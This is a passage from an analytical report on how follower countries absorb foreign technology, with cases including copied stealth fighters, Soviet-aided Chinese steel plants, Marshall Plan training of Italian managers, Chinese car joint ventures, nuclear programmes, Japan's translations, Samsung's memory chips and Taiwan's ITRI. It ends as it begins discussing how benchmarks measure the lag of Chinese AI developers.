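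They also compare prices. A J-20 cost an estimated $100–120 million and an F-22 about $143 million, so the Chinese aircraft was 16 to 30 per cent cheaper, though they give the saving as 14 to 20 per cent. The price gap is weak evidence of how much copying saved, because imitation should reduce the cost of research more than the cost of building each aircraft, and wages differ between the two countries.

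The comparison of times has a similar weakness. In the late 1990s China had experience only in building fighters to Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. It then developed a stealth fighter in the time that the world's leading aircraft industry had needed, which may be slow for a copy but is fast for a country that started so far behind. The value of espionage depends on how long China would have taken without it, which nobody knows. The National Interest's *China's J-20 Stealth Fighter* reports that James Anderson, a former senior Pentagon official, thinks espionage saved China time and resources.

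Two cases are also too few to separate the effect of complexity from that of the follower's starting position. Germany had little experience of building large warships, but its industry was excellent. Six inches of armour plate from the German firm Krupp gave about as much protection as eight inches of British plate. China had no such lead in anything needed to build a fighter. The Tu-4 also fits the argument awkwardly, because Soviet engineers counted about 105,000 parts in the B-29, far more than one would expect for the 1940s from Gilli and Gilli's figures, yet had a copy in the air within two years.

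The Tu-4's engineers, unlike the J-20's designers, had a complete aircraft to copy, and they worked to tolerances that a good workshop could measure. A stealth aircraft can lose its low visibility to radar if three screw heads stick out by less than an eighth of an inch, and the blades of a modern jet engine depend on casting methods that nobody can work out by examining the finished part. So the number of parts may matter less than how precisely a maker has to control the manufacturing process.

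Software is a harder case for the theory. Gilli and Gilli count 1,000 lines of code in an American fighter of 1958 and 5.6 million in the F-35, a newer stealth fighter, and treat the increase as a barrier to imitation. More code is harder to rewrite, but a thief who obtains it can copy 5.6 million lines as easily as 1,000. They answer that software works only if it fits the hardware it runs on, and a Chinese aircraft has different hardware. This is convincing for a fighter but less so for a technology whose code runs on general-purpose chips, as most AI code does.

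The article's targets included Michael Horowitz's earlier statement that specific technologies are not difficult to copy. Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh replied in the journal's *Correspondence* (2019). The Gillis also wrote in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that China lagged in jet engines and aerospace software as well as in stealth.

In *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady, 2019), the brothers said the most common objection to their argument was that a government with enough will can get what it wants. Mauro Gilli replied that some production methods take long experience, however determined the government is, and that China had been working on fighter engines since the 1980s. He accepted that having stolen designs is better than not having them, but said they may be out of date or leave out how to make the materials. Neither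 brother claimed that catching up was impossible.

China has kept building the J-20 since then. National Security Journal's *China's J-20* notes that China now has many of them, though they may still be less stealthy from some angles than the best Western jets. In 2025 the United States still had more F-35s than there were other fighters of that generation in the world, according to Asia Times' *The myth of Russia and China's peer stealth threat* (2025). American officers also doubt that China has understood what it copied. Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) reports a US Air Force analysis which found that Chinese experts attribute American success to advanced technology. The analysis puts more weight on how the air force combines stealth with its other aircraft, which China could not learn from a stolen blueprint.

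## Transfers with the owner's help

Someone who steals a design has no one to explain it, whereas an owner who helps usually supplies both machines and teaching. Because the two come together, it is hard to tell how much each contributes. Two historical accidents in the 1950s separated machines from teaching. The Soviet Union stopped helping Chinese industry before the work was finished, and the United States cut the budget of a programme for Italian firms after they had applied. In both China and Italy, similar businesses therefore received different kinds of help, and economists have since compared their records.

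### Soviet help for Chinese steel

In the 1950s the Soviet Union agreed to build copies of whole Soviet factories in China, in a programme known as the 156 Projects (the final number was 139). The projects cost about $80 billion at 2020 prices, equal to nearly half of China's GDP in 1949. The Soviet Union charged China world market prices for the machinery and lent it a tenth of what it had asked for.

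*Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) follows the programme's 304 steel plants over four decades. Each plant was meant to get the latest Soviet machinery and about three years of teaching by Soviet experts. Engineers would take classes in mathematics, physics and chemistry, supervisors would learn planning and quality control, and technicians would learn to run the machines.

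Most of this help came late or not at all. Soviet factories could not keep up with the orders, and fires, floods and railway accidents destroyed some of what they made. The experts had to learn to use the newest machines before they could teach others, and their translators took longer than expected to learn Chinese. The plants started work with old Chinese equipment while they waited. Then the alliance broke down, and in July 1960 the Soviet Union suddenly withdrew its experts and stopped deliveries. By that time, 98 plants had received both machinery and training, 91 had received only machinery, and 115 had received neither.

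Chance played a large part in how much Soviet help each plant received. Plants in Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan were all meant to copy the same blast-furnace plant in Volgograd. The furnaces for Baotou and Tangshan left in 1957, but a fire destroyed the one for Taiyuan. The Soviet instructors arrived in 1958, trained the workers in Baotou and had to go home before reaching Tangshan. Gardner Clark, a specialist on the Chinese steel industry, visited all three plants in the early 1960s. Baotou was making high-quality steel. Tangshan had the same modern furnace, but its workers were copying Soviet designs "without thinking" and scrapping an enormous amount of what they made. Taiyuan was still using its old equipment.

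The wider results were similar to those from these three plants. For two years, plants that received only the new machinery produced no more than plants that received neither machinery nor training, probably because their staff were still learning to use it. Their output rose to 12 per cent above that of the unaided plants in the seventh year, but the advantage then shrank and was no longer statistically significant after 20 years. Plants that also received training produced 7.9 per cent more than the machinery-only plants after two years, 19.1 per cent more after 20 and 48.7 per cent more after 40. Both groups used about the same number of workers and amount of coke and iron, so most of the difference was in productivity.

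These figures imply that between the second year and the twentieth, output grew about 0.5 per cent a year faster in the trained plants than in the machinery-only plants. Over the next 20 years the difference was about 1.1 per cent a year. Three years of teaching therefore acted more like a lasting increase in a follower's own speed than a single disclosure. The later acceleration roughly coincides with China's opening to trade in 1978 and reforms that let plants keep more of their profits. Perhaps the trained plants could not use everything they knew until they had more freedom.

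The advantage of Soviet machinery seems to have faded mostly because the machinery aged, since output in the unaided plants hardly grew. By the late 1960s, new methods of making and casting steel had rendered Soviet equipment obsolete. The trained plants were much more likely to adopt these methods, when China had little contact with other countries. Soviet experts had encouraged these plants to set up research laboratories, and the plants later opened schools for their own technicians.

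Much of what the experts taught was fairly ordinary. Workers who sampled the molten metal systematically could determine its chemical composition in two minutes instead of 50 and correct problems before the steel was finished. The trained plants also did more preventive maintenance and had fewer breakdowns. A manual could have covered some of this, and the experts took their technical materials with them when they left. The machinery-only plants may therefore have lacked written knowledge as well as teachers, and the study cannot show how much of training's benefit came from tacit knowledge.

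Giorcelli and Li found no sign that the most promising plants had received the most help. Before the transfers, the three groups had similar output, staff, planned delivery dates and access to coal. The government could not easily redirect help either, because each machine was meant for a particular plant and each team of experts had learned to use particular machines. Managers in a planned economy have reasons to exaggerate their output, but the later difference between the groups also appears in separate records of which technologies the plants adopted.

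Two limits matter more for judging other transfers. Nine of the plants that Giorcelli and Li counted as trained were still receiving help when the experts left, but they had already received 32 to 35 of the planned 36 months. The study therefore provides little evidence on the value of a course that stops halfway. It also can't isolate the effect of training, because no plant received training without machinery.

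### American help for Italian firms

Some Italian firms did receive training alone. As part of the Marshall Plan, the US Productivity Program took European managers to American firms to learn how they were run, and offered cheap loans to buy American machines. In five Italian regions, small and medium-sized manufacturers could apply for a study trip, a loan or both. In 1952, after the firms had applied, the United States unexpectedly cut the budget and limited the programme to one province in each region.

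This allowed Giorcelli (2019), in *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers*, to compare firms that received the help they applied for with firms that applied for the same help but lost it to the budget cut. Firms that never applied were smaller and less productive to begin with, so comparing against them would have been misleading. About 800 firms had applied for training alone, 1,200 for machines alone and 1,600 for both. In the five years before the programme, sales, employment and productivity had grown at similar rates in the chosen and the excluded provinces, according to Giorcelli's appendix.

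Microeconomic Insights' *How management practices drive firms' performance in the long run* reports that productivity in firms that sent managers to America for training rose, relative to the comparison firms, by 15 per cent within a year and by 49.3 per cent over 15 years. After 15 years, 90 per cent of the firms that sent managers were still in business, against 68 per cent of the comparison firms. If the comparison firms that closed were the weakest, the productivity figures understate the benefit of training. But Giorcelli measured productivity by revenue, so a firm that could charge higher prices would look more productive. When Giorcelli (2016) allowed for pricing power in a draft of the study, the effects were smaller but followed the same pattern.

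Firms that received only machines improved gradually for about ten years, then stopped. It is unclear whether they kept their gains. The published abstract says that their performance "flattened out", while Microeconomic Insights says that in the long run they were no better off than firms outside the programme. UCLA Economics' *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfer* points out that ten years is a plausible lifespan for a machine, and that Italian firms probably lacked the know-how to repair foreign ones. Managers who trained in America brought back new practices, including regular maintenance. More than 90 per cent of the trained firms adopted these practices within three years, and they were still using them 15 years later.

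Training and machines also reinforced each other. In firms that received both, productivity rose by 12.1 per cent more over 15 years than the sum of the two separate effects, as Giorcelli explains in an article for ProMarket. Firms that received only training found it easier to borrow as their performance improved, and they invested some of the money in plant and machinery. A follower that cannot buy the complementary inputs it needs would lose this part of the benefit.

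Machines alone mainly benefited firms that were already productive, and weaker firms may not have been able to make full use of them. Training helped larger firms that had been less productive the most. This may partly resolve the disagreement over whether a wide gap helps or hinders a follower, since a weak firm has the most to learn from training but may gain little from machines alone.

Hardly any of the new know-how reached other Italian firms. Managers rarely changed jobs, and 88 per cent of those who had visited America were still with the same firm 15 years later. The trained firms also had no reason to explain their methods to competitors. In China, where the state owned every plant, the trained steel plants taught engineers and technicians from related plants. Plants with supply links to the trained plants were 19.2 per cent more productive than those linked to plants that had received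 only machinery. How far know-how spreads after a transfer seems to depend a good deal on whether people move between organisations and whether those organisations compete.

### Foreign partners in Chinese car making

Foreign carmakers in China had good reason to teach their Chinese partners as little as possible, since the partners could become competitors. To build cars there, they had to form a joint venture with a Chinese company, and from 1994 they could own no more than half of it. The government hoped the Chinese partners would learn enough to make good cars of their own. The first joint ventures, in the 1980s, mostly assembled imported kits, so the Chinese partners had learned little. The 1994 rules banned kits and required local parts and research centres. China lifted the limit on foreign ownership in 2022.

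The malfunction rate of domestic Chinese car models fell by more than 75 per cent between 2001 and 2014, according to a 2024 version of the study by Bai and colleagues. Domestic models had 65 per cent more malfunctions than joint-venture models in 2001 and 33 per cent more in 2014. These figures do not show that the joint ventures caused the improvement, because Chinese companies could also have improved through their own research or learned from foreign carmakers without a joint venture.

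To isolate the effect of partnership, Bai, Barwick and colleagues (2025), in *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading*, looked at each car's particular strengths. BMW's cars have strong engines, and Toyota's use little fuel. If know-how passes between partners, the cars that BMW's partner Brilliance makes on its own should have relatively good engines, and those of Toyota's partner FAW should be relatively fuel-efficient. They found that when a joint-venture model scored one standard deviation higher on some aspect of quality, the Chinese partner's own models scored about 0.1 standard deviations higher on it than other domestic cars did. This resemblance is roughly a sixth as strong as that between two models from the same joint venture.

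The resemblance between Chinese companies' strengths and those of their foreign partners seems to come from learning, rather than from companies choosing partners with strengths like their own. It also appears for joint ventures formed in the 1980s and 1990s, when most Chinese carmakers knew too little about passenger cars to have such strengths, and it emerged gradually, as one would expect from learning.

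Altogether, know-how that passed through partnerships accounted for 8.3 per cent of the quality improvement in the partners' own models. That is a small gain from a policy that caused bitter trade disputes, but it measures only the extra benefit of being a partner, compared with Chinese carmakers that had no foreign partner and could still hire people from joint ventures or buy from the same suppliers. ITIF (2024), a Washington think tank, summarises an economic model that gives a wider estimate: China's stock of technological know-how would be about 21 per cent smaller if no knowledge had spread from multinational firms. The two percentages measure different things, but the comparison suggests that much of what China learned from foreign firms did not depend on forced partnerships.

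Most of the know-how seems to have spread through workers and suppliers. Employees moved from joint ventures to Chinese carmakers, and suppliers that had learned to meet foreign standards sold to both. In an earlier draft of *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillover, and Industrial Quality Upgrades*, Bai, Barwick and colleagues (2023) estimated that the partners' greater exchange of workers could explain up to 54 per cent of the effect, and their larger number of shared suppliers up to 65 per cent. The two must overlap, since they add up to more than 100 per cent. Formal transfers hardly mattered, as only 27 of more than 10,000 patent transfers in the Chinese car industry came from a joint venture.

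The effect also grew with the number of cars the joint venture had built, but not with the Chinese company's own past production. Bai and colleagues take this to mean that the partners learned mainly by observing how the joint ventures worked. Many visitors to the early laser laboratories had learned the same way.

However, seeing the leader's methods closely is not always enough. General Motors and Toyota ran a car factory together in the United States from 1984 to 2010. General Motors tried to spread Toyota's production system to its other American plants but had largely failed after more than two decades. It can hardly have lacked engineers or money, so the cause may have been closer to the problems Szulanski found in transfers within companies.

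### Nuclear partners

In nuclear weapons, the United States helped an ally that was already capable, while another government stopped helping its ally partway through. The United States had stopped sharing atomic secrets in 1946, even with Britain, its wartime partner. Britain continued alone and tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In 1958 Congress allowed the exchange of weapons information with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own. Britain qualified, and that July the two governments signed an agreement that is still in force.

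Congress had in effect made absorptive capacity a condition of receiving help. British designers knew enough to judge what the Americans showed them and to ask useful questions. Britain soon decided to manufacture an American warhead instead of continuing with its own design. Its engineers still had to adapt the American design to British materials, factories and safety standards, which they called "anglicising" it. The British version entered service in 1961, about three years after the agreement.

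Three years is a useful figure because Britain had almost every advantage a follower could want. It already understood the technology, had access to the design and could consult the people responsible for it. Most of the three years went on adaptation, production and testing. Nobody can say exactly how much time the agreement saved, since Britain never finished the alternative.

China had less experience and a less reliable partner. The Soviet Union was helping it build a nuclear industry, and in October 1957 promised it a sample atomic bomb and the technical data for making one. In June 1959 the Soviet government said it would provide neither. Its nuclear experts left in 1960, at the same time as those in the steel plants. China tested its own atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967.

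China's first test came seven years after the Soviet promise and four years after the experts left. The Soviet Union had also needed four years with its stolen description. Besides the shredded design data, China had received equipment and training for its nuclear industry before the break. The withdrawal probably delayed the project, since a sample and full data would have saved the designers some work, but it also strengthened the government's determination to succeed alone. The project took its code name, 596, from the year and month in which the Soviet Union broke its promise.

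The shortage of skilled people probably explains much of why China could finish an atomic bomb without its teachers, while steel plants without training could not keep their lead. In 1957 fewer than 35 per cent of the engineers and technicians in Chinese factories had been educated beyond technical middle school. The government could gather some of the country's best scientists for a single weapons project, but not for hundreds of steel plants. The bomb project also had only to reach one fixed goal, whereas a steel plant had to keep improving for decades.

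### Success with little foreign help

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp of MIT examined the history of the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, in some twenty countries. Many of these programmes succeeded with small teams and little foreign help. Kemp concluded that governments cannot rely on technology controls to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

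This is evidence against the view that know-how passes only from person to person, since programmes that had little contact with an experienced one should then usually have failed. Small teams of competent engineers evidently recovered much of the missing knowledge through their own experiments. They also knew from the start that a centrifuge could work. Kemp's evidence shows that foreign help is often unnecessary for reaching an old milestone, such as a usable centrifuge. It is less informative about how quickly a follower can close the gap with a leader that keeps improving.

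The steel plants and the Italian firms are better evidence for how a follower catches up with a leader that keeps advancing. In both cases, the effects of training kept growing long after the teachers had left, while the advantage from machines alone stopped growing within about ten years. The effects of training lasted because people had learned to maintain, improve and eventually replace what they had received. China's nuclear programme also kept advancing after its Soviet advisers left. A leader that ends its cooperation after a few years therefore cannot take back everything the follower has gained.

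The simple catch-up model from earlier shows how much might remain. Suppose a follower six months behind gets open access to the leader's research, which doubles the speed at which it learns from the leader, and works with the leader's staff, which makes its own research 50% faster. The gap shrinks towards 2.6 months. If the leader then ends this access and diffusion returns to its old rate, the gap widens again to 5.3 months. But if the leader later stops advancing, the follower draws level in about nine months, compared with 12 if the cooperation had never happened. An observer who looked only at the lag could easily miss this lasting gain in the follower's own research speed.

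## How Japan, South Korea and Taiwan built the capacity to absorb

The Chinese steelworkers and Italian managers learned through programmes that foreign governments had set up. Japan in the late nineteenth century, and South Korea and Taiwan a hundred years later, organised their own learning by choosing which foreign technology to pursue and paying for people who could understand it, often long before they had much to sell.

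### Japan translates the Industrial Revolution

Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, searched library catalogues for technical books in 33 languages. In 1870, English, French, German and Italian accounted for 84 per cent of all technical books. Arabic had only 71, and Japanese was no better supplied than most other languages. By 1890, Japanese had more technical books than any language except English and French.

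The translators first had to create words, because Japanese had no terms for a railway or a steam engine. Two translators working alone would have invented different ones, so government translators built terms from Chinese characters that every literate Japanese knew. In 1866, for example, one of them translated "telegraph" as *denshin*, or "electric message". A government office called the Institute of Barbarian Books published an English–Japanese dictionary in 1862, and a much larger one, full of technical terms, followed in 1871. The number of new Japanese words rose from about 100 a year to more than 1,000.

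Japan translated eight Western technical books between 1500 and 1860, and the total had reached 608 by 1900. About three-quarters of the translators whom Juhász and colleagues could trace were government employees. Private publishers had little reason to pay for translations, because a rival could paraphrase one and sell it.

Progress was slow without such translations. Ishikawa Masatatsu, who set up Japan's first modern cotton mill, worked for a lord who owned an English book on spinning. Ishikawa read Dutch but not English, and translating the book into Dutch took a year. The mill opened in 1867, 11 years after the lord hired him.

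To test whether the books mattered more generally, Juhász and colleagues estimated how much each industry had to learn. They compared word frequencies in each industry's English technical manuals with those in summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852, giving less weight to words that appear everywhere, and scored the similarity from 0 to 1. Textile yarn scored 0.146 and lead 0.007, which makes sense because the Industrial Revolution transformed spinning but hardly changed lead production. The score does not depend on what the Japanese chose to translate, so it cannot simply reflect the government's guesses about which industries would do well.

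They then looked at exports from 37 regions in 93 industries between 1880 and 1910. When one Japanese industry scored a standard deviation higher than another, its exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster and its productivity 1.2 points faster. In the other regions as a group, exports in the higher-scoring industry grew 3 points a year more slowly. Regions where people spoke one of the four well-supplied languages did much better than the rest, but their coefficients imply a net effect of less than 1 point, presumably because they had already absorbed most of the useful knowledge in the old patents. The productivity figures are derived from trade flows, not factory records, so they do not independently confirm the export result.

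The timing is harder to attribute to other causes. Between 1875 and 1880, Japanese exports grew more slowly in the industries with the most to learn, as they did in other poor countries. The relationship between export growth and how much an industry had to learn turned positive around 1890 and was statistically significant by 1895. By then Japan had been open to trade for 37 years, and its new government had completed many of its main reforms two decades earlier.

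School attendance also rose in these years, from 40 per cent of boys in 1874 to 91 per cent in 1890, and from 15 to 72 per cent of girls. The government hired 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers, who provided about 9,500 person-years of work. A purchasing agent had advised bringing home an instructor with each machine. These teachers and pupils would have helped most in the same industries as the books did, so the study cannot separate their effects from those of the books, and it is better evidence for the whole programme than for translation alone.

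Few other governments could have afforded it. By 1884, a new land tax and other measures had given Japan's government about eight times as much revenue per head as China's.

### Samsung's memory chips

The management scholar Linsu Kim traced Korean industrialisation to firms' growing technological capability. His *The Dynamics of Technological Learning in Industrialisation* (2000) describes how competition, government policy, corporate strategy and culture shaped that growth. In Kim's account, Korean firms first duplicated mature foreign products, then imitated them with their own improvements, and finally innovated. Their speed depended on what they already knew and how hard they worked to learn more. Samsung's memory chips are the best-known example.

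Samsung took over a small firm called Korea Semiconductor in 1974, according to Asia Business Daily's *The Key Figures Behind Korea's D-RAM Success*. For the rest of the decade the firm made simple chips for televisions and household appliances, mostly under Japanese licence. It never became a serious chip business, but *The Fab*, an online history, credits it with giving Samsung a building and a few hundred trained workers. An engineer from the American chipmaker Fairchild also returned to Korea to teach at a new graduate school of science. Scores of students wanted to join his laboratory almost as soon as he arrived in 1975, according to StatNano (2022).

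Samsung's founder, Lee Byung-chul, spent much of 1982 consulting experts in the United States, Japan and Korea. Okuyama recounts in *半導体の歴史* (a history of semiconductors) that Lee wanted a site within an hour of Seoul because he doubted that world-class engineers would move to the provinces. In March 1983 Lee announced that Samsung would make DRAM, the chips that hold the data a computer is working on. He gave his staff a year to complete a production line for 64-kilobit chips.

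Speed mattered because memory chips went out of date quickly. The Korean research institute ETRI says that chip capacity quadrupled about every three years and that each generation could be sold for only five or six. A company that entered a generation four years late would have a year or two to recover the cost of its factory, probably at falling prices.

Samsung saved time by buying what it could. It licensed a chip design from the American company Micron for "a few million dollars", according to *FAB / VOL. II*, another part of the same online history, and obtained a manufacturing process from Sharp in Japan. It also recruited Korean engineers who had worked for American chipmakers. Some of them joined a new laboratory in Silicon Valley, which worked in parallel with a team in Korea and trained engineers from home. Samsung built its factory in six months instead of the usual two to three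 years, as Asia Business Daily's *History of D-RAM, the Hero of Korea's Semiconductor Miracle* reports. (In Samsung's own recollections, the whole team also went on a 64-kilometre night walk before starting on the 64-kilobit chip.)

The first samples were ready in December 1983, when Samsung was about four years behind the leaders. Samples of the next generation, 256 kilobits, followed in October 1984, about three years behind the leaders. In Korean accounts, the lag is usually given as roughly two years for the 1-megabit chip, six months for the 4-megabit chip, and nothing by the 16-megabit chip. In 1992 Samsung produced a working 64-megabit chip before its Japanese rivals. It had become the world's largest maker of memory chips within ten years of starting, according to IMD's *Samsung Electronics Co., Ltd. (A)*.

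These lags depend on whether one counts prototypes or mass production. ETRI points out that American and Japanese firms already had prototypes of the 4-megabit chip in 1985, when Korea was still far behind on much simpler chips. A prototype can precede mass production by years, so comparing other firms' prototypes with Samsung's factory output would make Samsung look further behind than it was.

The licence covered only the beginning. Samsung had to design later generations of chips itself because nobody would sell them to it. By the 1-megabit chip, its two laboratories were competing, and Samsung chose the design from the team in Korea. The engineers who had gone to Silicon Valley to learn were now at least as good as their teachers, if only on this product.

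DRAM was also a good choice for a follower. Chipmakers knew that the next chip would hold four times as much, and customers could switch suppliers easily because the product was standard. Samsung was also lucky that a 1986 trade agreement between the United States and Japan propped up the price of Japanese chips just as Samsung needed buyers. S. Kim, a researcher at the University of Sussex, noted that Korean firms had reached the frontier in only a narrow range of products, while the country's wider system of research and innovation remained weak.

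### Taiwan sends its engineers to RCA

In Taiwan the government learned the technology first, then passed it on to companies. It founded the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) in 1973 with 400 employees, only ten of whom had doctorates, according to Asterisk's *The Institute Behind Taiwan's Chip Dominance*. Officials had looked into why technology transfers failed, and according to Business Next, the usual reasons they found were too little spending on research, no support after the transfer, and untrained staff.

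Based on this diagnosis, ITRI's advisers wanted the full ability to manufacture chips, including a demonstration factory whose products ITRI would sell abroad (Taiwan Insight, *A Short History of Semiconductor Technology in Taiwan*, 2024). They did not want a turnkey plant, which a supplier builds and hands over ready to run. Critics, including some engineers of Chinese descent in the United States, thought a research institute should not make and sell products.

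In March 1976 ITRI signed an agreement with RCA, an American electronics company, as part of a four-year project costing $10 million. The first 19 engineers left for training in April, according to IT History Society's *Chintay Shih*. Futu's *The hero behind Taiwan's semiconductor industry* puts the eventual number at 37 and the length of the training at a year. RCA also agreed to pass on later improvements to its process and to buy back some of the chips. The buy-back presumably taught the engineers a good deal, because it gave them a customer who knew how to judge a chip.

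RCA's process was well behind those of the best American factories, making features 7.5 microns wide (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre) when they had reached 3 microns. But it was reliable and used little power. Robert Tsao, who joined the project and later ran one of the companies that came out of it, remembered RCA's version of the technology as the best in the industry. In an interview for the Computer History Museum's *Taiwanese IT Pioneers* (2011), he said the engineers had learned design, packaging and testing as well as production.

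ITRI mastered the transferred process, but the gap remained because leading American and Japanese companies were by then moving to 1.5 microns. United Microelectronics, which ITRI spun off in 1980, could not compete with them in their main products. Taiwan's largest success came later, when Morris Chang founded TSMC in 1987 to manufacture chips that other companies designed.

It is hard to say how much of this success Taiwan owes to RCA, because the people behind it had acquired much of their know-how in ordinary American jobs, which no agreement covered. Chang had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments, according to the South China Morning Post's *Taiwan became top chip manufacturer with US help. Can it stay there?* The National Academies' *Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute* reports that ITRI's founder had worked out his strategy with an engineer at RCA's laboratory. One of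 the project's early leaders had left a computer company in San Diego to join.

### Learning or accumulation

According to Sarel (1995), in *Growth in East Asia*, the average South Korean in 1990 was 638 per cent richer than his parents had been in 1960, compared with 72 per cent for people outside Asia. Park and Lau (2015) divide those who explain East Asia's growth into assimilationists, who think it came mainly from learning foreign technology, and accumulationists, who think it came mainly from adding capital and labour.

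In *Asia's Next Giant* (1989), Alice Amsden made the best-known assimilationist case for Korea. She argued that the state disciplined the firms it subsidized. It controlled the banks, and firms that wanted cheap credit had to meet targets, above all for exports. Many poor countries subsidized firms without demanding anything in return. Her evidence came from inside companies, and she did some of the research with Linsu Kim.

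Steel is one of Amsden's strongest cases. In 1969 the World Bank helped to block a proposed steel mill because Korea "had no comparative advantage in the production of steel". The government built a mill anyway, with Japanese money and engineers, and its steelmaker became one of the most efficient in the world. The case shows that experts can be badly wrong about what a follower can absorb. But Amsden studied mostly successful firms, and a few successes are not enough to establish that discipline caused them.

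The economist Alwyn Young thought the whole premise of a productivity miracle was mistaken. His argument, published as *The Tyranny of Numbers* (Young 1995), uses the same accounting as the studies of total factor productivity described earlier:

$$\Delta \ln Y = s\,\Delta \ln L + (1-s)\,\Delta \ln K + \Delta \ln A$$

Here $Y$ is output, $L$ is labour adjusted for hours and skills, $K$ is capital, $s$ is labour's share of income and $A$ is total factor productivity. The table applies the formula to averages from Young's working paper (1994), in percentage points a year.

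| Economy | Output growth | From labour | From capital | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1966–90 | 10.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| Taiwan, 1966–90 | 9.1 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| Hong Kong, 1966–91 | 7.3 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Singapore, 1966–90 | 8.5 | 2.7 | 6.1 | −0.3 |

The Korean and Taiwanese figures exclude agriculture. Brazil's productivity grew by 2 per cent a year between 1950 and 1980, and West Germany's by 3.7 per cent a year between 1950 and 1973. Productivity growth in Korea and Taiwan was therefore unexceptional, but their inputs grew unusually fast. Investment in Korea rose from about 5 per cent of GDP in the early 1950s to nearly 40 per cent in 1991, and the share of workers with at least some secondary education rose from 27 to 75 per cent in 24 years.

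Paul Krugman brought Young's results to a wide audience in 1994 by comparing the Asian economies to the Soviet Union, which had also grown quickly by adding capital and labour. He expected Asian growth to slow as Soviet growth had, because such increases have limits. Secondary school enrolment, for example, can't keep rising once every child attends.

Young's arithmetic is convincing, but it does not rule out learning, because much of what a follower country spends on learning appears in the growth accounts as an input. A Samsung engineer's schooling counts as labour, and the factory counts as capital. Assimilationists also ask why the returns on investment did not collapse. Korea's capital grew by nearly 14 per cent a year, and Korea could hardly have put so many new machines to good use unless people were learning to run industries new to the country. The accumulationists are right, though,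 that know-how alone would not have produced the growth, which also required people to save money and build factories.

Nathan Lane's *Manufacturing Revolutions* (2025) tests one part of the dispute with better data. It examines South Korea's heavy-industry drive, which President Park Chung-hee launched in 1973, when he feared that the United States would withdraw its troops. The drive gave steel, shipbuilding, electronics and three other sectors cheap loans and, to a lesser extent, trade protection. Interest rates on such loans averaged 5 percentage points below the benchmark. The drive ended in 1979, after Park's assassination.

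Lane compared the targeted industries with other Korean manufacturing before and after 1973. The two groups had followed similar trends before the drive. Afterwards, output in the targeted industries grew 128 per cent more than in the others, and output per worker about 17 per cent more. The targeted industries were also about 11 percentage points more likely to gain a comparative advantage in world markets. Lane found similar results for exports when comparing them with the same industries in other countries, so a worldwide boom in heavy industry is an unlikely explanation.

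The effect on total factor productivity was smaller and less certain. Between 1980 and 1986, plants in the targeted industries were 0 to 6 per cent more productive than other plants, and only three of Lane's five estimates differed significantly from zero. Most of the extra output evidently came from extra inputs, as Young would expect. Lane still finds signs that the targeted industries learned more from production experience. The gains in exports also continued to grow after the subsidies ended, as one would expect if firms had learned something. The study cannot show whether Amsden's discipline was necessary, because the favoured industries received the loans and the conditions together.

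By Young's own figures, productivity in Korean manufacturing fell by 0.9 per cent a year between 1975 and 1980, while capital grew by 21 per cent a year. Productivity then rose by 5.1 per cent a year over the next five years, so an early verdict would probably have been misleading. Some of this rise was recovery from a recession in 1980, but staff also need time to learn to run new factories well.

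### Buying the technology and staying behind

An account of three successful countries may credit their success to habits that unsuccessful countries shared. The cotton industry offers a check, because Chinese and Japanese mills could both buy British machines. Japan had no modern mills in 1870. By 1910 its spinning and weaving mills produced 96 and 98 per cent as much per unit of capital as British ones, according to figures by the economic historian Gregory Clark that Juhász and colleagues cite. The Chinese figures were 79 and 66 per cent. Japan's engineers may explain some of the difference, since the more productive Japanese mills tended to employ at least one with a college education, but the two countries also differed in government and in many other ways.

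South Korea is a second check. It had chip factories well before Samsung's decision in 1983, but ETRI describes them as simple assembly plants that did subcontract work and did not advance at all in the mid- and late 1970s. Foreign technology was in the country for years, but hardly anyone in the industry learned to design or make an advanced chip, and nobody had asked or paid them to.

China invested in technical learning after 1949, but rapid growth began only after 1976. It had about 1,000 technical books in 1950 and more than 30,000 by the early 1960s, many translated from Russian, yet income per head in 1961 was barely above its 1950 level. Juhász and colleagues blame the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution, and conclude that written knowledge is necessary but not sufficient. Their conclusion is reasonable, but like absorptive capacity, it can explain almost any outcome after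 the event.

The assimilationists have trouble explaining Latin America. Brazil and Mexico matched or exceeded Korea's productivity growth for decades, at least by Young's measure, but did not catch up with the rich countries. Korea's advantage was that it also invested far more. Lee (2012) nonetheless argues that countries get stuck at middle incomes because their firms fail to build technological capability. Both explanations may be right, because firms that cannot master a new industry have little reason to invest in it.

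### How long absorption took

Samsung took about ten months to go from its decision to a sample of a licensed chip, and then about nine years to overtake the leaders. Because it started four years behind, it covered at least 13 years' worth of their progress in those nine years, moving almost one and a half times as fast as they did. The whole process took 18 years, counting from Samsung's purchase of Korea Semiconductor in 1974.

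Whole industries took longer. Taiwan had its first chip company four years after the agreement with RCA, but TSMC did not overtake the world's most advanced manufacturers until the late 2010s, about 40 years after the first engineers went to America. In Japan, clear signs that industry was using what people could now read appeared in the export figures 33 years after the first government dictionary.

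In each case, rapid progress came late. Samsung could use Micron's design within months because it already had workers who had made chips, a supply of Korean graduates, and experienced engineers willing to return to Korea. The same licence would probably have been much less useful to Samsung in 1974.

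## How far Chinese AI developers lag and what already reaches them

Chinese AI developers today are more like Samsung in 1983 than in 1974. They employ people who can use what they learn, and much American know-how reaches them without a sharing agreement. Such an agreement could add only what they don't already get, so an estimate of its value has to start with how far behind they are and how they have stayed that close.

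### How evaluators measure the lag

Estimates of the lag come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that evaluators give to many models. A benchmark usually covers a narrow skill, and it stops being informative once the best models solve nearly all of it. Evaluators therefore combine many benchmarks using item response theory, a method originally meant for comparing students who take exams. In its simplest form, the probability that model $i$ solves task $j$ is

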